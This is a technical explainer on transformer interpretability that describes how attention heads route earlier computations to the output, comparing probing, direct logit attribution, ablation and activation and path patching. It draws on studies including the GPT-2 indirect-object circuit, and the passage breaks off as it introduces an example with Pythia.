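# How attention heads carry a transformer's early decision to its output

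## What an attention head does, and what carrying a decision means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has its own position in the network, and much of the computation at a position uses only the information already there. But the right next token often depends on something the model computed at an earlier position. A model may compute the decision "yes" halfway through a prompt but not output it until the end. Attention heads, small units that copy information between positions, are the only parts of the model that can carry the decision to that final position.

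Interpretability researchers want to know which heads do this in a given case, and how. This is hard mostly because a head both selects the positions to copy from and transforms what it copies, and a change in either can produce the same change in the output.

### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers read from it and write to it. Whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from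 the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ holds the initial token vectors and the other terms are the outputs of the layers so far. Because the stream is a plain sum, one can ask how much each component put into it. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for a fixed input does little more than multiply everything by a common factor.

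The two terms in the sum come from the two parts of a layer, the MLP and attention. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at one position, without access to other positions, and adds the result back at the same position. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads the stream at the current and earlier positions and adds its output to the stream at the current one.

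After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Experiments on heads often track the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate token minus that of another, because anything that raises both equally leaves the difference unchanged.

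### Where a head reads, and what it writes

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The output of a head at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions up to and including $i$:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets the share of position $j$ in the mix for position $i$. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights for each $i$ add up to 1. The matrix $W_V$ compresses the stream into a much smaller vector, often of 64 or 128 entries, and $W_O$ writes that vector back into the stream at position $i$. The two matrices form the OV (output and value) circuit, which determines what the head copies and in what form.

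Much of this is copying. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, about 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly raised the logits of the tokens the head attended to. But heads can do more than copy. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", a limited set of heads carries the step from "small" to "large".

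The weights come from a separate calculation, the QK circuit (query and key):

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $d$ is the size of the head's small vectors. The query $W_Q x_i$ comes from the position that receives the information and the key $W_K x_j$ from the position that supplies it. The score $s_{ij}$ is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed and linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues exploit this. If one writes each stream vector as a sum of features, directions with a describable meaning, then the score becomes a sum over pairs, one feature from the query side and one from the key side, and one can rank the pairs by size.

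The ranking explains scores but not weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so the weight on one position can fall because the score of another rose, even if nothing changed at the first. In models that use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key matrices according to position, the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

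Each attention score uses a single query vector and a single key vector. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this limit in *Multi-Token Attention*. They gave small transformers blocks of five random letters and asked for the block that contained two given letters. Models with ordinary attention failed on 51.6 per cent of cases on average, though the three training runs varied widely, while models with a variant that combines neighbouring queries and keys failed on 0.1 per cent. For an ordinary head to find a position, the information that identifies it must already be written there, often by another head. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that some heads first copy "Aunt" information onto the "Sally" token, and that other heads, at the second "Aunt",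 search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

Elhage and colleagues classify how two heads work together by where the earlier head's output enters the later head. Output that enters the query or key changes where the later head attends, while output that enters the value changes what it moves. In the second case, the two heads together behave like a single head.

### One change in the output, two possible causes

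In a simple example, the residual stream holds "yes" with strength 4 at an earlier token A and "no" with strength 4 at another earlier token B. A head at the end of the prompt attends 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, which corresponds to an attention score gap of about 2.2, and its OV circuit copies both values unchanged. The head adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the "yes" logit and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the "no" logit, so the logit difference is 3.2.

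Now swap things.

| What A and B hold | Attention to A and B | Gain for "yes" | Gain for "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", "no" | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| "no", "yes" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| "yes", "no" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| "no", "yes" | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

In the second row, the head reads from the same position but the contents of that position have changed, while in the third row the contents are unchanged and the head reads from a different position. The head's output is identical in both cases and moves the logit difference by 6.4, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the logits or the head's output alone.

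The result in the last row is easier to misinterpret. In a real model, the key and the value both come from the same residual stream, so swapping the streams at A and B may move the attention too. If the head's query matches whatever looks like "yes", the attention moves with the "yes" to its new position and the output doesn't change. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on the contents of A and B, even though tracking those contents is all the head does.

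Separating the causes requires holding one of them fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe how to hold selection fixed by running the model once, recording all attention patterns, and then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones. Any remaining change must come from content. The opposite intervention changes the attention weights and leaves the content alone. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) contains a clear example with Molmo-7B, a model that takes images as well as text and can answer by giving the coordinates of points. The experimenters replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another and measured how much likelier the model became to produce the other point's coordinates. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19. Because the image stayed the same, the change in the answer came from where the heads read.

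### Copying, selecting and fetching

An early decision is a choice among possible outputs, represented at an earlier position or layer, that affects the model's later output. A routing head is a head through which such a decision reaches a later position. At least three different situations would look like "carrying" a decision if they weren't examined closely.

The simplest case is copying a finished decision. The model computes "yes" at position A, nothing at any other position competes with it, and a later head attends to A and copies the "yes" forward. The content at A determines the answer, and the head's attention can be the same on every prompt. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) argues that something close to this happens in two small open models, where particular heads sustain an early commitment and no later layer corrects it.

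Selecting among stored candidates works differently. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question asking what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. All three letters are available to copy, whichever is right. The researchers found a fairly small set of heads that generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice reply. A "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B acts through the key to make these heads favor that option.

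This case doesn't fit the label neatly. Something had marked 1945 as correct before the heads selected it, so one could fairly say that the decision came first and the heads only read it. But the decision is then held in whatever lets the heads find the position, while the heads copy only the letter. Someone who inspects only the copied content will find "B" but not why the answer wasn't "C". Attribution graphs, which chart how internal features affect one another on a single prompt, originally had this gap.

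There may also be no early decision, since a head can fetch a constraint late, when the model needs it. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model use the right pronoun. The earlier word carries information such as "plural", but the model chooses a pronoun only after that information arrives. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) raises a similar possibility for rhyme, where features at the rhyming position are thought to shape the queries of the heads that bring the rhyme information over.

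Late fetching is easy to mistake for copying a decision, since in both cases the output depends on an earlier position through a head. Changing "plural" to "singular" at the earlier word will change the pronoun either way, so this experiment doesn't distinguish the two. A better comparison uses two prompts that impose the same constraint but lead to different words. If moving the earlier state from the first prompt into the second makes the second produce the first prompt's word, then the earlier state held more than a constraint.

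### What a claim of routing has to show

Someone who claims that a given head routes a decision is claiming four things:

1. The information is at the earlier position.
2. The output depends on it.
3. Its effect passes through the named head.
4. Comparable heads do not have the same effect.

Researchers often test whether information is present with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is recoverable, but not whether the output depends on it. The formula for a head's output shows why. Suppose a probe reads "yes" from position A without error. No later head carries the "yes" to another position if they all give A an attention weight of zero, or if they attend to A but their value matrices map the "yes" direction to zero. A head reads only a small subspace of the residual stream, whereas a probe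 can use any direction in it.

A more basic problem is that the activations of a deterministic model are a function of the prompt, so anything that follows from the prompt may be recoverable from them, and a probe can learn to compute it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, encountered a version of this problem when trying to decode the routes a model had not chosen in a symbolic environment. Identifying the chosen candidate can be enough to determine the unchosen one. In a redesigned experiment that removed this shortcut, the probe scored 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. Sion rightly does not conclude that the model lacked the information, since a failed probe shows only that this probe could not find it in that place.

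*Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued for testing whether a model uses information by removing it from the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They split the activations into features and ranked these twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features flipped 6 per cent when only the probe relied on them, and 1 per cent when they were chosen at random.

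The mismatch also runs the other way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. They used both probing and activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the activation at an image patch containing an object, yet replacing that activation no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same image patch, but replacing the activation there with the one from a two-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the input image still had one object.

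Their tentative explanation is that attention heads still read from the object patches in the middle layers but have stopped by the end, so the well-formed count isn't passed on. The evidence doesn't establish this, and the model is a small vision network with a synthetic task. Still, the finding is a serious warning that information can be easiest to decode at a point where nothing reads it any more.

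### From some effect to this head's effect

After establishing that the output depends on the earlier information, we still have to test whether the head carries it. Isolating one head takes some care because the usual implementation stacks the small vectors of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, so the result no longer has a separate slot for each head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that tried to remove a head by zeroing a slice after this multiplication. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects of doing this had almost no correlation (0.057) with the effects of correctly removing the head before the multiplication, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

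Even when a head is removed correctly, the result can mislead us about what it carried. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model by Alibaba, on sums with clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats (natural-logarithm units), compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head at the prompt positions reversed 82 per cent of that drop. These results alone would suggest that this head carries the requested operation.

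Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying broad context from the prompt, not "add". Transfer between prompts is a stricter test than routing, since a head might deliver a decision in a form that later layers can use only in that prompt. But the control still shows that an effect through a head need not come from the information being studied.

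Jacopin counts a head as a routing head when an intervention significantly changes its attention from the output position to the position of the early commitment. In the yes/no example, this definition includes the head whose weights swap. It excludes the head whose weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 while the contents it reads change, even though that head transmits the whole shift of 6.4. It would also include a head whose attention changes a lot but whose OV circuit writes nothing relevant.

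Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so the damage from removing one head means little without a baseline. Huang chose five heads on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing them did 0.412 nats of damage on average, against 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind did as much damage as the selected heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) also recommends many random draws matched in depth, for models that process images. Studies often use simpler baselines. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), removing the three heads that best carried relational information hurt two Gemma-4 models more on a set of abstract puzzles than removing three random heads did.

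Beating the baseline shows that the heads matter for the task, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Huang's five heads had a somewhat larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but the advantage over random heads was weak (p = 0.078) and faded in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a statistically clear effect in Qwen3-8B that still fell one to two orders of magnitude short of the standard for specificity.

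The comparison can also fail because the claim covers too few heads. In an experiment on rhyme, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found no measurable effect from any single head but a large effect from five together. A fair comparison for such a group uses other groups of the same size from the same layers.

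## Attention weights and direct contributions to the output

A single run of an unmodified model is enough to measure each head's attention weights and the amount its output adds directly to each logit. These measurements take little compute, so researchers often start with them when looking for the heads that carry a decision. The two can give conflicting results, and some very important heads add almost nothing directly to the logits.

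### Splitting a logit among the heads

The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $u_y$, the row of the output matrix that belongs to that token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the initial token vector. Direct logit attribution computes these terms. A head's term splits further by the position it reads from. Leaving aside the final normalisation, position $j$ contributes

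$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

through a head at position $i$, and adding up $\phi_{ij}$ over all $j$ gives the head's whole direct contribution. To attribute a logit difference, one replaces $u_y$ with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The 3.6 and 0.4 in the earlier yes/no example were direct contributions of this kind.

Sorting the terms by size ranks the heads, but sometimes the ranking suggests that individual heads contribute little to the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applied the method to 50 small transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. The second layer's MLP contributed on average 7.5 times as much as an individual head, and all heads together accounted for less than 15 per cent of the variance in the logits.

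Attention's apparent share of the direct contributions to the output depends on what one counts as a component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared counting whole heads with counting the 64 channels inside each head. Attention's share was two thirds higher when whole heads were counted than when channels were.

### The final normalisation

Before the output matrix, the model divides the final stream $r$ by $\sigma(r)$, roughly the standard deviation of its entries. (It also applies some linear steps, which one can fold into $u_y$.) The divisor depends on the whole stream, so the terms no longer contribute independently. The usual remedy is to record $\sigma(r)$ during the run and treat it as a constant. A component with output $c$ then gets

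$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{u_y^\top c}{\sigma(r)},$$

and the terms still add up to the logit. But taking $c$ out of the final stream would also change the divisor. The exact direct effect is

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u_y^\top r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{u_y^\top (r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}.$$

Suppose $u_y^\top r$ is 40 and $\sigma(r)$ is 2, so the logit is 20. If one head supplied 2 of the 40, its direct attribution is 2/2 = 1. If removing the head also lowers the divisor to 1.95, the remaining logit is 38/1.95 = 19.49, and the head's exact effect is only 0.51. The 2.5 per cent change in the divisor roughly halves the head's effect because it also rescales everything else in the stream.

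Errors of this size occur in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed both quantities for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66. They also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant divisor, for which the gap was zero, as the algebra requires. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation had a gap of 58 per cent.

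These figures are for the logit of the correct token. The gap should usually be smaller for a logit difference, since the rest of the stream tends to contribute less to a difference than to a single logit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also argue that normalisation rescales all heads by about the same factor at a given step and so doesn't change their ranking. That is reasonable for the shared divisor, but removing a head changes the divisor by an amount that differs from head to head, so the ranking of heads with similar scores may be unreliable.

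### What a large attention weight leaves open

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is only one factor in $\phi_{ij}$. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example of two heads that read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One head has a weight of 0.30, but its OV circuit writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. The other has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. The same problem affected real methods for finding retrieval heads, which fetch facts from a long text. A common score counted how often a head's most-attended token was also the token the model produced next. The top head by this score reached 0.97 when the answer appeared word for word in the text and 0.03 when the model had to infer it.

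Gema and colleagues instead added up $\phi_{ij}$ over the relevant passage and subtracted the same sum over an equally long stretch of the remaining text. They then disabled the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B that ranked highest by this score, replacing their queries with averages. Overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000. It fell only to 0.292 when they disabled the top 50 heads by the older score, and disabling random heads made little difference.

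The experimenters also disabled the heads at the bottom of their ranking, which contribute strongly to the answer but draw that contribution from outside the relevant passage. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. The comparison addresses a possible objection that the test is circular, because removing heads that write towards the answer will lower the answer's logit whatever those heads are for.

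Attention weights still carry a good deal of information and are a reasonable first guess, though they fail badly on some models. When Gema and colleagues kept their comparison between passages but used only the weights, disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the score to 0.148. The rankings by weight and by contribution did about equally well on two of the six models. On Gemma-3-27B the weights did better, with a score of 0.118 after disabling 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for the ranking by contribution.

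A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant information to copy still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. In an original GPT-2 model that Baroni and colleagues examined, 55 per cent of heads gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention. The first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, and a head cannot copy a decision made at a later position from it, however large the weight.

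A head that attends to "Tower" may be reading information that other heads have copied to that position, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, rather than the word itself. Total attention also does not identify the inputs that matter. In the elliptic-curve models, the inputs for the primes 31, 13 and 19 mattered most, but other inputs received the most attention.

### Heads that rule out digits in Sudoku

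Attention weights and direct contributions to the output agree unusually well in a model trained on Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with 8 layers of 8 heads to solve puzzles by outputting one placement at a time. Each token stands for one digit in one cell, so every illegal placement has its own logit. The model solved 97.5 per cent of unseen grids. In the middle layers, linear probes perfectly recovered which digits each row, column and box already contained, while probes for the contents of single cells reached only about 80 per cent.

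Many middle-layer heads concentrate on one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured both this attention and the heads' direct contributions at the marker that ends the list of clues. If a head attends to three neighbouring columns and one of them already has a 7, the head lowers the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in that column and slightly raises them in the other two. If a column has no 7, the head raises the logits for a 7 there. The output vectors of tokens that share a digit and a row, column or box point partly in the same direction, which probably makes it easier for one head to act on a whole region.

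To test whether the heads suppress illegal moves, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many puzzles. They then compared placements that repeat a digit already in the head's region with the same kind of placement in a control region of the same type. Heads are named by layer and number, so L4H6 is head 6 in layer 4.

| Head | Region | Logit change in its region | Logit change in control region |
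|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A rise of 1.43 multiplies the odds of an illegal placement against an unaffected token by about four. Ablation includes effects that pass through later layers, which direct attribution leaves out, so the agreement between the two methods is a real check. But the check covers only three heads in one small model, and Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they haven't explained how the heads select their regions. The heads carry constraints rather than a finished decision, and the legal digit emerges when several constraints combine.

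Before the last MLP, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine for its cell in 98.8 per cent of cases where only one digit is possible. In that MLP, 91 neurons detect such cells, and each adds about 3 to the logits of all nine digits in the cell. These neurons therefore contribute a lot to the correct digit's logit, but almost nothing to the difference between that logit and another digit's in the same cell. They help the model choose which cell to fill and have almost no effect on which digit goes in it.

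### Working backwards from an output head

Direct attribution can find the head that writes the answer, but it doesn't explain what determines that head's attention. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) then investigated this in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. Their model has a two-layer encoder that reads the prompt and a two-layer decoder that writes the answer. Some decoder heads read from the encoder's positions.

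The prompts define symbols as colours and give examples of functions. Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and the example is "A S D = pink red". The function S gives the colour of the third symbol followed by the colour of the first, so the answer to "B S A" is "red blue".

Logit attribution, adjusted for the decoder's final normalisation, identified one head in the last decoder layer. It attends to the colour the model outputs next, with over 90 per cent accuracy for the first three output tokens, and its OV circuit writes in the direction of that colour's output vector. So the head copies colours, much as certain heads in GPT-2 copy names. Because red and blue are both available to copy, the hard part is attending to red first.

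Tang and colleagues traced the head's keys and queries separately. For the keys, they froze the queries at their normal values, averaged out the direct input from all encoder heads except one, and measured how well the output head still found the right colour. This is a form of path patching, which changes an activation only along a chosen route. Two encoder heads turned out to work in sequence:

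1. In the definition "A = red", the token A attends to the A in the question and picks up its position there, third.
2. The token "red" then attends to A and picks up "third" from it.

The queries come mainly from an earlier decoder head that attends to the colours in the function's example in order, starting with "pink" at the first step. Two other encoder heads have already written the positions of D and the function symbol S to that token. Tang and colleagues think the model compares these positions to determine that D is third. The resulting query for "third" matches the key at "red", and the output head copies red. Testing each head in isolation had worked for the keys, but for the queries several heads each held part of the information, so the researchers had to remove heads one at a time and observe the effect.

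They tested the account by swapping the position information for A and B at the first head in the key chain, with the queries still frozen. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, the one alternative that the account predicts. If the swap had only damaged the mechanism, the attention would have scattered. The swap did not fully control the output, because other heads do similar jobs.

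### Heads with almost no direct contribution

The four encoder heads in this account have a direct contribution of exactly zero, because they write to the encoder's positions and the logits are computed from the decoder's residual stream.

In an ordinary language model, the logits for the next token also come only from the residual stream at the last position, so whatever a head writes at an earlier position contributes nothing to them directly. This severely limits direct attribution as a method for studying early decisions, because it can find the head that writes a decision at the last position but not the heads that helped form it earlier in the prompt.

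Even at the last position, a head can affect the output indirectly, by changing a later head's query or the input to a later MLP. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that an upstream trigger head in Qwen3-8B contributed less than 1 per cent of the direct attribution at the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports that removing late heads with zero direct attribution still changed a Gemma model's preference between the two signs, because those heads acted through later MLPs.

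The ranking favours late layers because their outputs project more directly onto the logits. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* examines, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components of the later half changed 32 per cent of predictions, compared with 29 per cent for the earlier half.

The tuned lens is a partial correction. It is a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from the stream at that point. Gema and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-27B and found two heads in layer 11 that the direct ranking had missed. But a linear map can't recover a contribution that points towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

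Direct attribution can also overstate a head's effect, since a later component may cancel what the head wrote. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching, which does capture indirect effects. The lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, which is well above chance but low for two methods meant to find the same heads. In Gemma-3-12B, the direct attribution list included several first-layer heads that were absent from the patching list. The experiment can't show whether later layers undo what those heads write or other heads make up for the loss of any single one.

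## Activation patching and path patching on short-answer tasks

Direct attribution measures only what a head writes straight to the logits. Activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another prompt, also measures how later layers respond. Path patching limits the swap to a chosen route, such as the one into a later head's query. Researchers have applied path patching to planned rhymes, but tasks with a one-token answer are easier to study because a single logit difference measures the outcome.

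### Activation patching step by step

To find where a model handles the location of a landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at one position, with the stored value.
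3. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the normal Colosseum run.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions.

The experimenter holds only the overwritten activation fixed. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries something that differs between the two prompts.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. The answer to both the Louvre and Colosseum prompts is a place, so patching between them can't reveal the components that detect that the answer should be a place. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead reveal components that track the language.

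Researchers usually convert the result into a fraction. Let $\Delta$ be the logit difference between the right answer and the rival, measured in the clean run, in the run on the altered prompt and in the patched run. Two common scales are

$$\text{lost} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{restored} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}.$$

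The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which is for models that score the quality of answers, divides by the original difference, as in the first formula. A value of 1 means the patch has removed the preference entirely, and a value above 1 means the patch has reversed it.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the altered run, and a patch into the clean run lowers it to 1. By the first formula, the patch has removed 67 per cent of the preference. By the second, the patched run is 67 per cent of the way from the altered run to the clean one, so the patch has removed only 33 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which formula each study used before comparing their percentages.

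### Breaking the answer and restoring it

An experimenter can patch in either direction. Noising puts an activation from the altered run into the clean run, to see whether the model loses the right answer. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the altered run, to see whether the model recovers it. The two methods can identify different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, noising any of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds them all. Denoising A alone doesn't help because B still holds the wrong content, and only denoising C restores the answer. If either input is enough, the pattern reverses. Denoising A or B restores the answer, but noising A alone has no effect because B still works.

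Restoring an answer also gives little evidence of where it came from. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a head that copies "Nobel" onto the token "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the altered prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize". But the neuron produced that output only because the head had copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Similarly, restoring the last head on a route can bring back an answer that other heads determined much earlier.

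### Path patching

Patching a head can change everything downstream, so a large effect on the output doesn't show which path carried it. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might write to the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies the result. Patching A and B one at a time can produce the same effects in both cases, but path patching distinguishes them.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to study GPT-2 small. To measure how one head, the sender, affects a receiver such as the query of a later head, they:

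1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the altered prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the altered run, while freezing every other head at its clean output.
3. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond, and record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

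The change in the logit difference in the last run measures how much the route matters. Freezing the other heads prevents the sender's effect from passing through them. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the measured change is the sender's direct effect on the logits. The sender's effect through other heads is its indirect effect.

This direct effect is broader than direct logit attribution because it includes the responses of later MLPs. "Indirect effect" also has another meaning in causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind these methods, where it can refer to the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the component under study. In that sense, a head that writes straight to the logits can have a large indirect effect.

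### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching for the task of indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of such prompts, and the average difference is 3.56. Accuracy varies with the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the model's failures on this task and counted 79.7 per cent of its answers as correct.

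The researchers made the altered prompts by putting three unrelated names in the same sentence, so no name appears twice. They traced the route backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow from the beginning.

Two duplicate token heads, as the researchers call them, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Two induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first, with help from earlier heads that copy information about each word to the next token. All four output the position of the first "John". When the researchers replaced these outputs with outputs from prompts that implied a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the next heads on the route. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell less than 8 per cent as much.

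The next heads are the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, where S stands for the subject, John. At the last token, "to", they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Their output changes the queries of the heads that supply the answer. It contains two signals, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name, and both steer those heads' attention away from "John".

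To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched the four heads with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. The table gives the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Signal about the name's identity | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

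Reversing the position signal alone changes the logit difference by 4.54, compared with 1.78 for the identity signal. Reversing both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The effects are roughly additive. If $P$ and $T$ are 1 for the original position and identity signals and −1 for the reversed ones, with $T = 0$ for an unrelated name, the logit difference is about $2.31P + 0.99T$. The position seems to be relative, because patching from prompts with extra text at the beginning left the logit difference at 3.57 as long as the distance between the two mentions of "John" stayed the same.

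Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then copy the answer, giving "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed a name's residual stream through these heads' OV circuits, that name was among the five highest logits over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers can copy "John" just as readily. When the researchers patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

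The model selects between two stored candidates, the names in the prompt, and the name movers' attention determines which one reaches the output. Earlier, at the second "John", the model registers which name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads carry this decision forward as the location of the name to avoid, so "Mary" enters only at the last step.

If the model does reject whichever name occurs twice, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

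The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. With every other head's output replaced by an average, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference, but it is still incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Those sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation. The study also left the MLPs mostly unexplained, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

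### An athlete's sport in Pythia

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied a case that looks more like delivering a finished answer. Each prompt gave the open model Pythia-2.8B one worked example about golf, then asked which sport an athlete played. The 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and the team kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent.

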